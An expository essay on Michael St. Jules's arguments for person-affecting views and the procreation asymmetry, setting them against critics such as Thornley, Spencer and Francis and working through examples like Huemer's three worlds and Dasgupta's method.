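# Michael St. Jules on Person-Affecting Views and the Procreation Asymmetry

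## What St. Jules holds, and the view it opposes

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. Much of it depends on whether adding a person with a good life makes the world better. On the total view it does, because the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of welfare, and a new happy person raises the sum. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how people fare, so adding a happy person is not in itself an improvement, though the new person may benefit parents, friends or strangers.

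Indifference is harder to accept when the new life would be miserable. In 1981 the philosopher Jeff McMahan described the resulting pattern of judgement, now usually called the procreation asymmetry. If a person's life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong moral reason not to create them. If their life would be worth living, that is no moral reason to create them, or "only a relatively weak" one. Even a weak reason, multiplied by enough possible people, could outweigh most other concerns. Michael St. Jules defends a version of the asymmetry in which a life's being good is not even a weak reason to create it.

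St. Jules is an independent researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. St. Jules lists interests from decision theory to wild animals, and many of the 2024 posts are about fish and fishing. This may be why St. Jules often writes about "moral patients", meaning any beings whose welfare counts, where philosophers write about people. Four writings matter most here: a 2019 post defending the asymmetry; *Repugnance and replacement* (St. Jules, 2024), on choices among three populations; *Radical empathy*, a sequence of five pieces, mostly from January 2025, based on the idea of caring about exactly what others care about; and St. Jules's comments in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate that Tremlett hosted in March 2025.

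### Kinds of person-affecting view

According to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, person-affecting views all hold that the moral weight of a person's welfare depends on when that person exists, or on whether the person would exist whatever one chose. They differ in cases like the following. Suppose someone can create Alice, who would have a lifetime welfare of 10, or Bob, who would have 50, or no one. Zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad, and the choice affects nobody else. On the total view, creating Bob is best, creating Alice is second best and creating no one is worst.

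Someone with a narrow view compares welfare only between options in which the same individuals exist. No one exists in more than one of these three options, so they have no welfare to compare and treat the options as equally good or as incomparable. Raising Bob's welfare to 5,000 would not change that judgment.

A wide view also prefers creating a better-off person to creating a different, worse-off one, so it favours Bob over Alice. As St. Jules stressed in Tremlett's symposium, this does not imply that creating Bob is better than creating no one. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, uses "wide" in a different sense, defending "wide" principles on which coming into existence can benefit a person, which St. Jules's wide views do not require.

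Wide views do have a logical drawback. If "no better than creating no one" meant "exactly as good as creating no one", then Alice and Bob would both tie with the empty option, and so with each other, and Bob could not be the better choice. Someone with a wide view therefore has to say that a happy life and no life are incomparable, or let the ranking of two options depend on which others are available. St. Jules does the latter, and so rejects the principle that forbids such dependence, the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

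Presentists count only the welfare of people alive at the time of the choice, while necessitarians count only the welfare of necessary people, those who exist at some time whichever option one picks. Alice and Bob are neither present nor necessary, so neither theorist has a reason to prefer any of the three options. If instead Alice will be born next year regardless, and the choice affects only whether her welfare is 10 or 50, the necessitarian counts her fully and prefers 50. The presentist still has no reason to prefer either outcome, because Alice is not yet alive.

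None of this yet gives the asymmetry. Suppose the options are to create Alice with a life of misery, at −10, or to create no one. Alice is a contingent person, meaning that she exists under only some of the options. A necessitarian ignores contingent people and so sees nothing wrong with creating her. An asymmetric view needs an extra clause, and *Repugnance and replacement* gives a direct one, under which necessary people count and so do contingent people whose lives are bad.

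| View | Bob at 50 or Alice at 10? | Bob at 50 or no one? | Alice at −10 or no one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Bob | Bob | No one |
| Narrow, presentist or necessitarian | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Wide | Bob | No preference | No preference |
| Narrow and asymmetric | No preference | No preference | No one |
| Wide and asymmetric | Bob | No preference | No one |

St. Jules has moved between the views in the last two rows. In April 2024, St. Jules tentatively preferred an asymmetric, wide-leaning version of a method from the economist Partha Dasgupta. In a later comment, St. Jules reported growing sympathy for narrow asymmetric views.

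### The nonidentity problem

The dispute between narrow and wide views comes from the nonidentity problem, which is to explain what is wrong with creating a worse-off person when the alternative was to create someone else. The problem arises in large-scale policy as well as in parents' choices about when to have a child, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives the example of climate policy. Serious action today would change when and how people conceive children, over a wide area and for a very long time. The people who later live in the milder climate would mostly be different people from those who would have lived in the hotter one, so the policy probably makes no particular future person better off.

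In Tremlett's symposium, the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill argued that surely any of our actions changes who exists, and asked St. Jules in what sense we then benefit future people. St. Jules conceded that in the strict narrow sense we probably benefit them little or not at all, but he gave two other reasons for concern. On a wide view it is still better if the people who come to exist are better off, and on an asymmetric view it is still good to prevent bad lives.

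A narrow view with the asymmetry added can support preventing miserable lives, because doing so requires no comparison between different people. But only the wide view can support making good future lives better when the improvement also changes who lives them.

### The case for creating happy people

Thornley defended the opposing position on the same forum, under the username EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*. His "simple argument" has three premises: some things are good, such as happiness, love, friendship, beauty and knowledge; we can bring more of these things into the world by creating happy people; and the more good things there are, the better. Thornley concludes that creating happy people can be good, and that person-affecting views are therefore false.

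That conclusion is weaker than the total view, because one could accept it and still give a new happy life less weight than an equal gain to someone already alive. But it is enough for an opponent of St. Jules. The first two premises are very hard to doubt, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the third.

The classic person-affecting reply, of which Thornley finds an early version in work by Jan Narveson from 1967, attacks that third premise with two claims:

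- **The Person-Affecting Restriction:** for one outcome to be better than another, there must be someone for whom it is better.
- **Existence Anticomparativism:** to exist is never better for someone than never to have existed, and never worse either.

Both claims are appealing. It is odd to call an outcome better when it is better for nobody. And if existing were better for Bob than not existing, then not existing would apparently have to be worse for Bob, but in that case there would be no Bob for it to be worse for. Now suppose the choice is between creating Bob at 50 and creating no one. By the second claim, creating Bob is not better for him, and it is not better for anyone else because the choice affects nobody else. By the first claim, then, creating Bob does not make the outcome better, even though it adds good things to the world.

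But the same steps also apply to a miserable life. Suppose Alice would have a welfare of −10. Existing is not worse for Alice than not existing, and nobody else is affected, so creating Alice does not make the outcome worse. Thornley concludes from this that at least one of the two claims is false, and the reply needs both to block the simple argument.

A defender can try to repair the second claim by keeping only half of it: existing can be worse for a person than not existing, but never better. This gives the right verdict about Alice and keeps the right verdict about Bob. But it also seems to assume the asymmetry, and Thornley asks for an explanation of why existence should be able to harm a person but not benefit them. To answer him adequately, St. Jules has to find something about miserable lives that counts against creating them and has no counterpart in happy lives. St. Jules looks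 for it in the interests people have in the outcome that actually comes about, where a miserable person has a complaint and a person never created has none.

Even a successful repair leaves the nonidentity problem where it was, since the two original claims also imply that creating Alice at 10 is no worse than creating Bob at 50. One could simply accept that verdict, as narrow theorists do. Thornley tries to close this exit with an argument from the philosopher Tomi Francis. Adam already exists, and there are three possible outcomes:

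| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Steve |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 99 | 100 | does not exist |
| E | 100 | 99 | does not exist |
| F | 99 | does not exist | 1 |

D and E are equally good, because Adam and Eve just swap welfare levels. E is better than F, and even someone who ignores Eve and Steve should agree, since Adam is better off in E. So D is better than F. But Adam has 99 in both D and F, and the only difference is that D contains Eve at 100 where F contains Steve at 1, so it is better to create the happier person.

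The argument is good, but a narrow theorist has one way out. Eve counts when D is compared with E, because she exists in both, but she doesn't count in a comparison that includes F. A theorist who lets the relevant people change with the options can therefore accept both comparisons but refuse to combine them. St. Jules already accepts this kind of departure from ordinary ranking, so the argument does not refute St. Jules outright, but it does show that retreating to a narrow view doesn't avoid the departure.

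In the comments, St. Jules granted that Thornley's arguments against many person-affecting views were good, even by St. Jules's own intuitions, and that they left little room for a plausible one. The later essay *It's Good To Create Happy People* goes further, calling the case against the person-affecting view "about as good as the case against any view in philosophy gets".

### How confident St. Jules is, and of what

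Despite that concession, St. Jules expressed near-certainty a year later that there is no non-instrumental benefit from creating moral patients. When Tyler John, another invited participant in Tremlett's symposium, asked how asymmetric St. Jules took things to be, St. Jules answered "~100%" on that claim and "pretty high" on the parallel claim about creating new desires or preferences in those who already exist. St. Jules had thought much less about how to weigh pleasure against suffering within a being who will exist anyway, and could imagine the answer matching a classical utilitarian's. St. Jules's preferences among complete theories of population ethics are also tentative.

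St. Jules is a moral anti-realist, specifically a subjectivist, who denies that there is any truth about the asymmetry independent of people's attitudes. This also affects how St. Jules responds to objections, such as one from Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford. Mogensen finds it much more plausible that we have no obligation to create happy people than that creating them fails to make the outcome better. St. Jules was unsure how much the distinction matters. On St. Jules's account, what is better or worse for someone, or from some particular perspective, comes first, and whether there is also such a thing as "the good" is not very important. A reader who shares this starting point will find the third premise of the simple argument much less obvious than Thornley does.

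OscarD, a forum commenter, doubted that anyone should be close to 100% confident on such a question, because population ethics is hard, human minds are weak compared with other possible minds, and our descendants' ethical views might be far subtler than ours or quite different. St. Jules replied that the figure described what St. Jules would expect to keep endorsing under idealised reflection. The asymmetry is among St. Jules's strongest moral intuitions, and St. Jules said of any others that conflicted with it, "I'd sooner give those up instead."

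The reply answers only part of the doubt. It explains why the figure is not a claim to have settled a question about the moral universe. But the figure is still a prediction of what a person would endorse after ideal reflection, and OscarD's reasons for humility also apply to predictions about one's own future judgement, particularly when the imagined reflection goes far beyond anything a human mind has carried out. And if the confidence reflects the strength of one person's intuition, as St. Jules's anti-realist framing suggests, it doesn't support the asymmetry for readers who lack that intuition, and they would need to be persuaded by the arguments.

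## Why bad lives count against creation and good lives do not count for it

Thornley's challenge was to explain why existence should be able to harm a person but not to benefit them. St. Jules can meet it without denying that existence benefits anyone. The 2019 argument starts from the claim that people have interests only in outcomes where they exist at some time. In January 2020 St. Jules reduced it to three steps in *MichaelStJules's Quick takes* (2019), a running thread of short comments:

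1. In an outcome where someone never exists, they have no interests, so nothing about them gives a reason to think another outcome better.
2. In an outcome where someone has a bad life, they do have interests, and not existing would have served those interests better. Other things being equal, choosing that outcome is a mistake.
3. Someone with a good life may have an interest in existing. But that interest is there only if they are, so it cannot count against an outcome in which they never exist.

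The first two steps make up the procreation asymmetry. St. Jules was agnostic about whether happy people have an interest in having come to exist, and the argument does not depend on the answer.

The second step does require nonexistence to be better for a miserable person than her life. Existence Anticomparativism, the second claim in the classic person-affecting reply, rules this out. St. Jules relies here on a point from the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. If a person exists, a world without her can be better or worse for her than her life. It doesn't follow that things would have been better or worse for her if she had never existed, because then there would have been no "her". The philosopher Jack Spencer compares this to preference in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*. A person can prefer a world in which she never exists, even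 though she would have no preferences in that world.

### Arrows and stable choices

The 2019 post illustrates the argument with a diagram. Positive, neutral and negative existence form a column on the left, and nonexistence is on the right. An arrow from one state to another means that an individual in the first would have a stronger interest in being in the second. Arrows run up the column because anyone who exists has an interest in faring better. One arrow runs from negative existence to nonexistence, and none start at nonexistence.

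St. Jules calls a choice unstable if an arrow leads from the chosen outcome to another and no arrow at least as strong leads back. After making such a choice, one would want to undo it. Creating a miserable person is unstable, but creating no one is stable, and so is creating a happy person if nothing better was available for them.

St. Jules took the idea from the philosopher Johann Frick. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) rejects the view that well-being is something to promote and argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. In procreation, this means I have a reason to ensure that if I create a person, their life is at least neutral. I can comply by creating a person with a good life or by creating no one, much as I can obey "if you make a promise, keep it" by never promising anything.

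Frick rejects actualism, the view that one should judge an option by the interests of those who exist if one takes it. St. Jules's argument is actualist. St. Jules didn't know the term in 2019 and later said that more standard actualist accounts might be better.

Frick's conditional reason to make any new life at least neutral also doesn't explain the whole asymmetry, because it does not imply that we lack a further reason to create good lives. St. Jules has conceded this point, which comes from an earlier version of Bykvist and Campbell's *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025). Bykvist and Campbell find Frick's account more plausible than its predecessors but still criticise it. St. Jules suggests that one could get the missing half of the asymmetry by adding that all our reasons are conditional in this way, though an opponent will naturally ask why they should be.

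### Bruers's reversal

Stijn Bruers, who has his own population theory, raised much the same question in the comments on the 2019 post. Under St. Jules's principle, roughly, X is *worse* than Y if the people in X would have a stronger interest in Y, and the people in Y would not have an equally strong interest in X. Bruers rewrote it so that X is *better* than Y if the people in X would have a stronger interest in X, and the people in Y would not have an even stronger interest in Y.

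The rewritten principle looks just as reasonable, but it reverses the asymmetry. A happy life is now better than nonexistence, because the happy person has an interest in it and no one in the empty outcome has an opposing interest. Nonexistence is no longer better than a miserable life, because no one in the empty outcome has an interest in staying out of existence. Bruers pointed out that St. Jules requires someone to exist at the tail of each arrow, and that one could equally require someone at the head.

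St. Jules granted that this was a good point and replied that only the original principle guarantees stability. Parents might knowingly conceive a child whose life will be unending misery, because they give that harm no weight beforehand. Once the child exists, they do count the harm, and they end the child's life for the child's sake. They then do this again and again, knowing each time that they will change their minds. This resembles a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the trader but together only lose money. Parents who decide against having a happy child don't face this problem, because no child exists to make them reconsider.

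The example is weaker than it looks, because the parents change their minds only by giving weight to the existing child's interest in not existing. Someone who consistently followed Bruers's principle would give that interest no weight. St. Jules partly conceded this in the same comment, saying that one should probably not use this example to defend the principle if the principle is supposed to support the asymmetry.

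Bruers was "still not perfectly convinced". He wrote that St. Jules describes people in X as pushing us towards Y, but that one could just as well describe people in Y as pulling us there, and he asked why pulling should be immune to money pumps. He acknowledged that the instability resembled a problem in his own work and that St. Jules might be onto a valid argument. St. Jules answered that a pull has no force on someone who has chosen X, because the claims behind it exist only in Y.

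That is correct, but it assumes that claims matter only in outcomes where the people who hold them exist. Someone who thinks a possible child's happiness is a reason to create the child can agree that a child who never exists will never complain, and still think the parents passed up something good. Stability shows that childlessness will not lead to regret on the child's behalf, but a further argument is needed to show that absence of regret is the right test.

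### Caring about what others care about

The later sequence *Radical empathy* offers a different motivation, which starts from a November 2020 comment about a cow and calf distressed at their separation. St. Jules wrote that drugging them until they felt better would not be the right response, because "what they want is each other, not to feel better." On an object view, what counts is the thing a person cares about, such as the calf's return, not the satisfaction of caring about it.

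In January 2025 St. Jules combined this with actualism in a case about an adult, Alice, and a child, Bobby. In the outcome Survive, Bobby's parents live and Alice never meets him. In Adopt, his parents are killed, and Alice adopts him and comes to love him. His life with her is very good, but he would have been better off if his parents had lived. Alice knows this, and she loves him selflessly enough to wish they had. The question is which outcome is better on behalf of Alice's concern for Bobby, setting aside everyone else's interests.

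St. Jules chooses Survive, because Alice would prefer it in the only outcome where she has the concern. Other theorists have trouble reaching this answer for the right reason. Those who count a loving relationship as a good in itself would rank Adopt higher on Alice's behalf, although she would disagree. Those who ignore concerns that exist in only one of the outcomes would rank the two outcomes equally. Antifrustrationists, who hold that a frustrated preference is bad and a satisfied one is no better than none, do choose Survive. But considering this concern alone, they would find it just as good if Bobby died with his parents, which would appall Alice but would also prevent the concern from arising.

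St. Jules gives two arguments for the verdict and applies both to procreation. In the "deliberation path" argument, we imagine starting in each outcome and moving to another whenever the preferences in the current one favour it. In the "best in the outcome" argument, we ask whether each outcome is best according to the preferences of those in it. Suppose first that a new person would have a painful sensation and mind it, and then that they would have a pleasant sensation and like it, with nothing else at stake in either case.

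| Choice | Starting from nonexistence | Starting from existence | Best by its own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain or nonexistence | Stay | Move to nonexistence | Nonexistence only |
| Pleasure or nonexistence | Stay | Stay | Both |

Nonexistence passes trivially because it contains no preferences that could favour anything else. Existence with pleasure also passes, but existence in pain fails. So one should not create the person in pain, and may either create the person with pleasure or not.

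Real lives contain both pain and pleasure, and an actualist can weigh the preferences within an outcome against each other. The pleasures in a life with some pain can then make creating it permissible, but not obligatory. Pummer reaches a similar position in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, where suffering gives a requiring reason against creating a life and happiness gives only a permitting reason for creating one.

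### The symmetry objection

In a 2022 book, MacAskill wrote that any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing life is good. Another philosopher, Nick Beckstead, had made a similar case in 2013. If defenders of the asymmetry appeal to the victims of existence, critics can point to its beneficiaries, who are glad to have been born. If defenders appeal to complaints, critics can appeal to "anti-complaints".

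St. Jules's argument is a counterexample to the general claim because it treats complaints and gratitude alike, counting each in the outcome where someone has it. The miserable person's complaint counts against the outcome they are in, and the happy person's gratitude counts in favour of theirs. But gratitude for existing could count against the empty outcome only if someone in that outcome felt it. If one replaces suffering with happiness throughout the argument, it follows that creating the happy person is permissible, but not that anyone has a duty to create them.

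In December 2025 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the objection in *It's Good To Create Happy People*. One of its examples is a machine that creates babies over a furnace. The classic reasoning, which Thornley traces to Narveson, implies that the machine isn't bad, since the babies are no worse off than if they had never existed. The example counts against that reasoning, as Thornley's point about miserable lives did, but not against St. Jules, because once the machine has run, there are babies in agony who have every interest in its not having run.

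The same essay draws a second, harder parallel with bringing someone back from the dead. The person would not have existed without the revival, so by the classic reasoning it did them no good. An actualist can reply that, whether or not we revive them, the person once existed and wanted to go on living. But whether that desire still counts depends on whether we should care about preferences that nobody holds any longer, and St. Jules has intuitions both ways.

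In response to the essay, St. Jules said that the most plausible person-affecting views "let go of axiology as normally conceived", meaning they don't use a single impartial ranking of outcomes. Much of the essay's case assumes such a ranking and so doesn't apply to these views. But readers who think it is impartially better for a wonderful life to exist will see this as a large concession.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

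The actualist premise does not mention good or bad lives, so it does not presuppose the asymmetry, and some forms of actualism do not imply it. *The Parent Trap* argues that theories of this general kind fail to deliver the asymmetry. Its main example is a rule often called strong actualism, on which an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good, for the people who actually exist, as every alternative. Suppose we could create Misery, who would have a miserable life, and we don't. Then Misery is not an actual person and creating her would have been no worse for anyone who is, so the rule implies that we were permitted to create her. But if we had created her, the rule would imply that we acted impermissibly, because she would exist and the act would be worse for her.

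To get the asymmetry, St. Jules has to judge each option by the people in *that* option. Spencer supplies an independent reason for doing so, so this version of actualism need not be chosen just because it gives the desired answer. He argues that a fact can make an option permissible only if the fact would still hold if one took the option. For example, someone's evidence may suggest they would be a good politician, but believing this would be strong evidence that they wouldn't be. It seems they are not permitted to believe it, since the support disappears once they do. The permission to create Misery fails this test in the same way. The permission to create no one passes, because if we create no one, there is still nobody for whom this is worse.

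Spencer's condition rules out strong actualism's mistake about miserable lives, but it doesn't show that only actual people count. Spencer says that people who don't find the person-affecting intuition compelling are unlikely to accept his theory. The case of Alice and Bobby doesn't show that only actual people count either. A rival object view could count exactly what people care about, but for everyone who would exist under any of the options. This view favours Survive, since Alice would prefer that in Adopt, and it gives no reason to want Bobby dead. Yet it also favours creating the person with pleasure, who would prefer to exist. So the case is good evidence against valuing the caring itself, but a defender of symmetry can accept everything in it.

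St. Jules therefore has an answer to the charge that any argument for one half of the asymmetry is also an argument against the other half. He has less of an answer for someone who starts from the view that the interests of merely possible people matter.

### Choices that condemn themselves

Judging each option by the preferences people would have if it were chosen creates another difficulty, since every option might fail. In Bykvist's example, if you marry, you will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that yours falls short and prefer to be unmarried. If you stay unmarried, you will have less exacting standards and prefer to be married. Suppose also that neither preference is better informed or more rational than the other. You will then prefer the alternative whichever option you choose.

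St. Jules solves this by comparing the strengths of the two preferences. Suppose that if you married, you would prefer being unmarried by 3 units, and if you stayed unmarried, you would prefer being married by 5. Then you should marry, because you would mind having made that choice less.

Spencer has a version with two people. We must create either Misery or Moremisery, whose life would be even worse, and no one else is affected. Whichever one we create would have an interest in our having created the other instead. Strong actualism implies that we ought to create whichever one we don't, so if we create Misery, we ought to have created Moremisery. Spencer finds this clearly false. St. Jules again compares the strength of the objections and concludes that we should create Misery, because Moremisery's objection would be stronger.

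Spencer offers two ways to complete his own theory, and one of them gives the same result. Under "hierarchical actualism", we first look for an option that would still be best if we chose it. If there is none, we minimise regret. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best alternative, judged as if we had chosen it. If Misery would have a welfare of −10 and Moremisery −20, the regrets are 10 and 20, so we should create Misery. If their lives would be equally bad, either choice is permissible. Under the other completion, "hardline actualism", both cases are true dilemmas in which every option is wrong. Spencer thinks this is defensible because if we create Misery, we have done something worse for an actual person and better for no actual person.

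The comparison of strengths was already part of St. Jules's 2019 principle, under which an equally strong or stronger interest in the other direction could defeat an interest in leaving an outcome. Comparing strengths requires a common scale for the preferences of people who never exist together, or of one person under two sets of ideals. The total view also needs comparisons between people, but in the marriage case it is less obvious what would make one preference stronger than the other, since the standards behind them differ.

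The solution also fails to solve the nonidentity problem when both lives would be good. Suppose we must create either Joy or Lesserjoy, whose life would be happy but less happy than Joy's. Whichever one we create would be glad of our choice, so the objection to either choice has zero strength. Spencer accepts this result. St. Jules can avoid it by adopting a wide view and considering "extra individuals" without regard to who they are, but that is an addition to the argument from actual interests.

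St. Jules's later comments refine the method without withdrawing the two-option argument. In an exchange about a way of making decisions when most of an act's effects are too uncertain to weigh, St. Jules criticised weak actualism, which permits any option that is best for the people in it. St. Jules considers this view short-sighted when there are three or more options, and thinks the decision-maker should reason backwards from what would happen later. The other participant wanted to leave open whether a happy person's gratitude could be a reason to create them. MacAskill and Beckstead disagree with St. Jules on this point.

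Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, uses a two-step choice to show that reasoning backwards also causes problems for actualists. At the first step, you can create only Alice, with a welfare of 3, or continue. If you continue, both Alice and Bob will exist, and you can give Alice 2 and Bob 5, or Alice 4 and Bob 1. At that point both are certain to exist, so you would choose 2 and 5 for the greater total. You foresee that this would leave Alice with only 2, so you stop at the first step and she gets 3. But then Alice is the only actual person, and you could have given her 4 by continuing and choosing 4 and 1.

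Gustafsson is arguing against strong actualism, so the case does not apply directly to St. Jules. St. Jules also has a reply. Discussing a similar case, St. Jules told Bentham's Bulldog that an outcome you know you would later turn down is not really one of your options. Here, Alice could have had 4 only if you had been willing to leave Bob with 1 once he was certain to exist.

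## Choosing among three or more possible populations

The actualist argument for the asymmetry compares two options at a time, and adding a third can change the result. Suppose we can create Alice with a welfare of 100, create her with a welfare of 50, or create no one, and the choice affects nobody else. Creating Alice at 100 is better than creating her at 50. The procreation asymmetry implies that creating her at 100 is no better than creating no one. If we can rank every pair of options, creating no one must then be at least as good as creating her at 100, and therefore better than creating her at 50.

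This verdict is not alarming by itself, because anyone who could give Alice 100 should not give her 50. But if we accept the independence of irrelevant alternatives, how two options compare does not depend on which others are available. Creating no one is then also better than creating Alice at 50 when 50 is the best life she could have. The same reasoning applies to a life at 100, since we can imagine one at 101. The result is antinatalism, here the claim that creating a person is worse than not creating them unless their life is as good as possible, other things being equal.

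St. Jules set out this derivation in 2019 and avoids its conclusion by giving up independence. On this view, creating Alice at 50 is wrong when she could have 100, but when she couldn't, creating her at 50 and creating no one are both acceptable. One of St. Jules's commenters compared this to having a child who will lead an ordinary life. Parents of modest means do nothing wrong by having such a child today, but in a utopia with plenty for everyone, it would be wrong to have a child and needlessly restrict them to that same life.

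### Huemer's three worlds

St. Jules tests theories on a case from the philosopher Michael Huemer. One million people already exist, and the future could go in three ways:

| World | Original 1 million | Another 99 million | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | do not exist | 100 million |
| A+ | 101 each | 1 each | 200 million |
| Z | 3 each | 3 each | 300 million |

A+ beats A, because the original people are slightly better off and the newcomers have lives barely worth living. Z beats A+, because the same 100 million people exist in both, and Z has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. Huemer uses these two steps to argue that Z beats A. This is the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. But someone with a person-affecting view will say that A beats Z, since each of the original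 people is 97 points worse off in Z and nobody in A is missing out by not existing. The three comparisons therefore form a cycle.

With all three worlds available, a necessitarian chooses A+, which is best for the million people who exist whatever happens. St. Jules suspects that the right choice is A. If the million chose A+, they would leave 99 million others at 1 when everyone could have had 3, and the population as a whole would have reason to wish for Z. If they chose A, each would have one point less than in A+, but nobody else would exist to have a claim against them.

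Dasgupta's method gives the same answer in two steps:

1. Eliminate any option that is worse than another option with the same number of people.
2. Among the options left, choose whichever is best for the necessary people.

A+ and Z have the same number of people and Z is better, so the first step eliminates A+. The second step compares A with Z, and the necessary people have 100 in A and only 3 in Z. This is the wide-leaning version because its first step compares options with the same number of people. In the narrow version, the first step compares only options with exactly the same people.

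Other theories that reject or revise the total view disagree about Huemer's case:

| View | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitarianism | A+ | The original million have 101, their highest level |
| Dasgupta's method | A | Z eliminates A+, and A is better than Z for the original million |
| Meacham's harm minimisation | A | Total harm is 1 million in A, 198 million in A+ and 98 million in Z |
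| Weak actualism | Z | Only Z is best for the people who exist in it |
| Thomas's 2023 view | Z | A+ beats A, Z beats A+, and nothing beats Z |

The philosopher Christopher Meacham measures the harm to a person as the gap between their welfare and the highest welfare they could have had, and counts no harm to those who never exist. A million people fall short by 1 in A, 99 million fall short by 2 in A+, and the original million fall short by 98 in Z. This method blocks the derivation of antinatalism about Alice, because creating her at 50 does her no harm if 50 is the highest welfare she could have. St. Jules recommended it in 2019 partly for that reason.

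By 2024 St. Jules thought Meacham's theory implausibly antinatalist after all, because the problem returns when several people's interests conflict. Suppose we could create three people with welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, create the same three all at 2, or create no one. In the first option one person is 1 worse off than they could have been, and in the second a different person is. Only creating no one involves no harm, so Meacham's theory requires it, even though every life we could create would be good. Dasgupta's method permits creating the three people at 2, since none of them is a necessary person and its second step doesn't rule it out.

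The philosopher Teruji Thomas also counts harm, but he compares options two at a time, and one beats the other only if it involves less harm *and* has higher total welfare. Z beats A+ on both counts. A involves less harm than Z but has a lower total, so neither beats the other, and Z is the only world that nothing beats. Nothing can beat Z whenever it has the highest total, because no other option can then win on both counts. Another problem with theories that select Z by adding up welfare is that, with enough newcomers, they can also select a version of Z in which the original million are miserable.

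Dasgupta's method also needs a clause about bad lives in its second step to produce the procreation asymmetry, and St. Jules offers two options. Suppose we could create ten people, nine at 10 and one at −10, without affecting anyone else. On the stricter rule, only the bad life counts, so the group scores −10 and we should not create it. On the more lenient rule, good lives can offset bad ones but can't raise the score above zero. The group's total of 80 then counts as zero, so we may create it or not. St. Jules finds the stricter rule intuitive, although it would rule out creating the group no matter how many good lives were added.

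### Repairing the first step

St. Jules acknowledges that the method is fragile. If Z had one more person, also at 3, no two worlds would have the same number of people, so the first step would eliminate nothing and the second would select A+. Adding one barely happy person to a world that nobody is going to choose should not change the result. St. Jules also found it unclear how to apply the first step when we don't know how many people an option would create, as is normal outside thought experiments.

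The proposed repair starts with a list of impartial theories and eliminates an option when every theory on the list ranks some other option above it. Suppose the list contains the total view and the average view, on which the better outcome has the higher average welfare. Both rank Z above A+, even with the extra person, so the first step eliminates A+. They disagree about whether A or Z is better, so both options remain, and the second step selects A. The first step also applies to gambles if each theory can be stated in terms of expected value. The second step would still need an account of who counts as necessary when an option might lead to different people existing.

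Much then depends on which theories are on the list. Tomi Francis, whose case of Adam, Eve and Steve appeared earlier, has another argument that shows this. A hundred people already exist, and they have three options:

| Option | The hundred | Ten billion others |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40 | do not exist |
| Equal | 41 | 41 |
| Unequal | 40 | 100 |

Equal seems better than Alone, because the hundred gain and the others have good lives. Unequal seems better than Equal, because a tiny loss to the hundred gives ten billion people an extra 59 points each. So Unequal is better than Alone, and the only difference is that Unequal adds ten billion happy people. In a comment on Thornley's post, St. Jules used Dasgupta's method to resist this conclusion. The method eliminates Equal in favor of Unequal, and the hundred have 40 in both remaining options, so they may choose either.

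Thornley found this more convincing as a reason to permit Alone than as a reason to deny that Equal is better than Alone. After all, everyone who exists in Alone would be better off in Equal, and the newcomers would have good lives on the same terms as everyone else. The repaired method doesn't resolve this either. The total and average views both favour Unequal over Equal, but a theory that gives absolute priority to the worst off favours Equal, where nobody has less than 41. If that theory is on the list, Equal survives the first step and wins the second. There is no obvious reason to leave it off, since St. Jules counts it among the plausible theories that all favour Z over A+.

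Another commenter objected to the order of the two steps. Comparing A with Z first would eliminate Z, and nothing would then rule out A+. As an example, the commenter changed only the original people's numbers, to 4 in A and 200 in A+. The total is then 299 million in A+ and 300 million in Z, so the first step still eliminates A+. The second step eliminates Z, because the original people have 4 in A and only 3 in Z. They therefore end up with 4 when they could have had 200 in A+.

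St. Jules replied that Z might not be better than this version of A+. Each original person would lose 197 points in Z, while each newcomer would gain only 2, and a theory that gives priority to large individual losses could favour A+. St. Jules also defended putting the impartial comparison first, arguing that a necessitarian who disregards the newcomers' gain altogether is infinitely partial to the original people. In this case, impartiality matters somewhat more to St. Jules than person-affecting intuitions do.

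This is a reason to prefer Z to A+, but the method leads to A instead, where the newcomers never exist and so gain nothing from the original people's sacrifice. The result makes more sense if choosing A+ would later lead to Z, because the original people would then be choosing between 4 and 3. But St. Jules would eliminate A+ even if no later switch were possible, and in that case the commenter's objection seems to me the better argument.

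In January 2025 St. Jules promised a more general theory that would turn any rule for choosing between two options into a rule for choosing among many. The overview of *Radical empathy* describes what is presumably the same project, a fifth piece that treats population ethics and changing preferences as multi-player games. By May 2026 the piece had not appeared in St. Jules's list of forum posts, whose newest entry was from 7 January 2025.

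### When a wrong option changes the verdict

In Huemer's original case, adding Z to a choice between A and A+ makes A+ wrong, even though Z is wrong too. Thornley compares this kind of pattern to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he learns there is also cherry.

Thornley uses the comparison in an argument against narrow views. Suppose we can create Amy at 1 or Bobby at 100. Narrow theorists permit either. Now add the option of creating both at 10. If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may give her 1 when she and Bobby could each have had 10. If creating both is permissible, we may lower Bobby's welfare by 90 to add a mediocre life. If the only permissible option is to create Bobby alone at 100, then adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone, as in the pie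 story.

St. Jules returned to the post in June 2024 and did not find the last result very counterintuitive. A narrow theorist has a reason to change the verdict on Amy, whereas Morgenbesser gives none for switching pies. St. Jules added that people can often force us to reconsider by revealing private information about our options, as the waiter does.

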